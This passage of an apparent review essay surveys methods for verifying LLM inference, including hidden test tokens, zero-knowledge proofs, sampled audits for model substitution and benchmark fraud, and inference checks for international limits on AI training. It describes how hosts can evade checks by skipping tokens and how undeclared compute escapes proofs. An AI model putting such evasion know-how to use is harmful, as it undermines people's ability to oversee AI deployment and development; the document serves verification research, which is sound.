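The checks in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* assume that the host computes on an encrypted prompt. The client hides three test tokens at random positions and sets the attention so that they don't affect the real prompt. It then compares the scores it receives for these tokens with a public list of the scores the model should produce. Differences between GPU batches changed the scores by at most about 11 in total, while a single step of further training changed them by at least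 471.

A host can cheat by processing only some of the tokens. If it skips one of 103 at random, it still passes the check 97% of the time, but it saves almost no computation. If it skips half, it passes about 12% of the time. The check also requires the model's weights to be public.

Private inference with a somewhat stronger version of these checks was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method its developers knew of, presumably zkLLM. Sable and FlashProve have since proved inference more than 15 times faster than zkLLM per weight and token, though on newer hardware. The hidden test tokens are therefore a good choice mainly for clients who already use private inference.

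### Whether full proofs are still too expensive

Anchuri and colleagues argue that full proofs remain infeasible because hosts run models so often and so quickly that verification must add almost no overhead. They cite zkLLM, which takes about 15 minutes per proof. Newer systems are much faster, but the argument still holds for proving every reply. At 70 times overhead, a host with 1,000 busy GPUs would need another 70,000. The argument is much weaker when the host proves only a sample of replies, because a few hundred proofs can protect a large volume of requests.

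Full proofs are most worthwhile when the model is closed and the client trusts neither the host nor the chip makers. Rerunning and fingerprints require someone who has the weights, and refereed delegation requires a second host that has them. Random paths need neither, but they reveal part of the model and give a weaker guarantee. A full zero-knowledge proof lets the client check the result without trusted hardware or access to the weights, and it keeps the weights secret. Of the two main systems, only FlashProve does all of this.

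Such audits can be affordable even though a default FlashProve proof certifies only one token. Suppose a host substitutes a cheaper model in 1% of replies, and the two models choose the same token 80% of the time. An audit of one random token then has a 0.2% chance of exposing the host, so the client needs about 2,500 audits for a 99.3% chance of exposing it at least once. In batches of 24, the audits take about 6.4 hours on an H100 and cost $16 if that GPU also costs $2.50 an hour. These figures assume greedy generation and texts that fit in FlashProve's window.

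### Which method suits which use

The best way to check for model substitution depends on who might be substituting the model. If a routing service claims to pass requests to a developer that the client trusts, the developer can sign each reply together with the prompt and the model's name. The router can't forge the signature, and signing takes almost no computing. If an independent host runs an open model, rerunning a random sample of requests or checking fingerprints is usually enough. Zero-knowledge proofs become useful when the model is closed and the client suspects its developer.

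Published benchmark scores suit proofs better because the developer has to prove them only once. South and colleagues describe a vendor that tunes a model for safety, reports its good safety results, and then serves the untuned version because it performs better. Using the same commitment for the benchmark and later replies prevents this. With ezkl, South and colleagues took 46 minutes to prove one token from a language model with only 250,000 weights, so proving scores for large models was not feasible.

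FlashProve's one-token proofs suit multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter. MMLU has 14,042 questions, and in Solberg's version the prompts average about 700 tokens. If every prompt fitted in the window, proving all the answers would take about 36 hours on one H100. Checking the proofs would take about 82 hours on a single processor core, and storing them would take 264 GB.

Here too, the developer could prove only a sample. It would publish a commitment to all its answers and then prove 500 that somebody else picks at random. If it had falsified 1% of the answers, the sample would have about a 99.3% chance of including at least one of them. Proving the sample would take 77 minutes, and checking it would take three hours. A genuine score can still be misleading, because a developer can train a model to do well on a particular test.

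If an auditor of a closed model can examine the weights under supervision, rerunning a sample is cheaper than any proof and also lets the auditor study the model. If the developer refuses access, the options are trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs. In practice, auditors often have to rely on the host's own logs, and noze notes that Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't record requests and replies unless the customer turns on logging.

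The most demanding use is checking compliance with an international agreement to limit AI development, an application Anthropic also mentions. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a summary by a self-described non-expert, argues that the tools are not ready. A pause on training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Working verification tools would let the data centres run again.

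*Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes a proposal to let data centres run approved models but not train new ones. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work or ask for zero-knowledge proofs of it. Proofs are especially useful between rival states, because neither side has to trust chips made by the other or hand over its models' weights.

A proof covers only the work a data centre declares. If the declared replies use 80% of its computing capacity, it could still train a model with the other 20%, even if it proved every reply. Inspectors would need other ways to find undeclared computing, such as measuring power use or counting chips. Lui supports work on inference checks but warns against devoting most of the technical and political effort to them. Verifying training is probably harder, but it would let an agreement permit some training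 instead of banning all of it.
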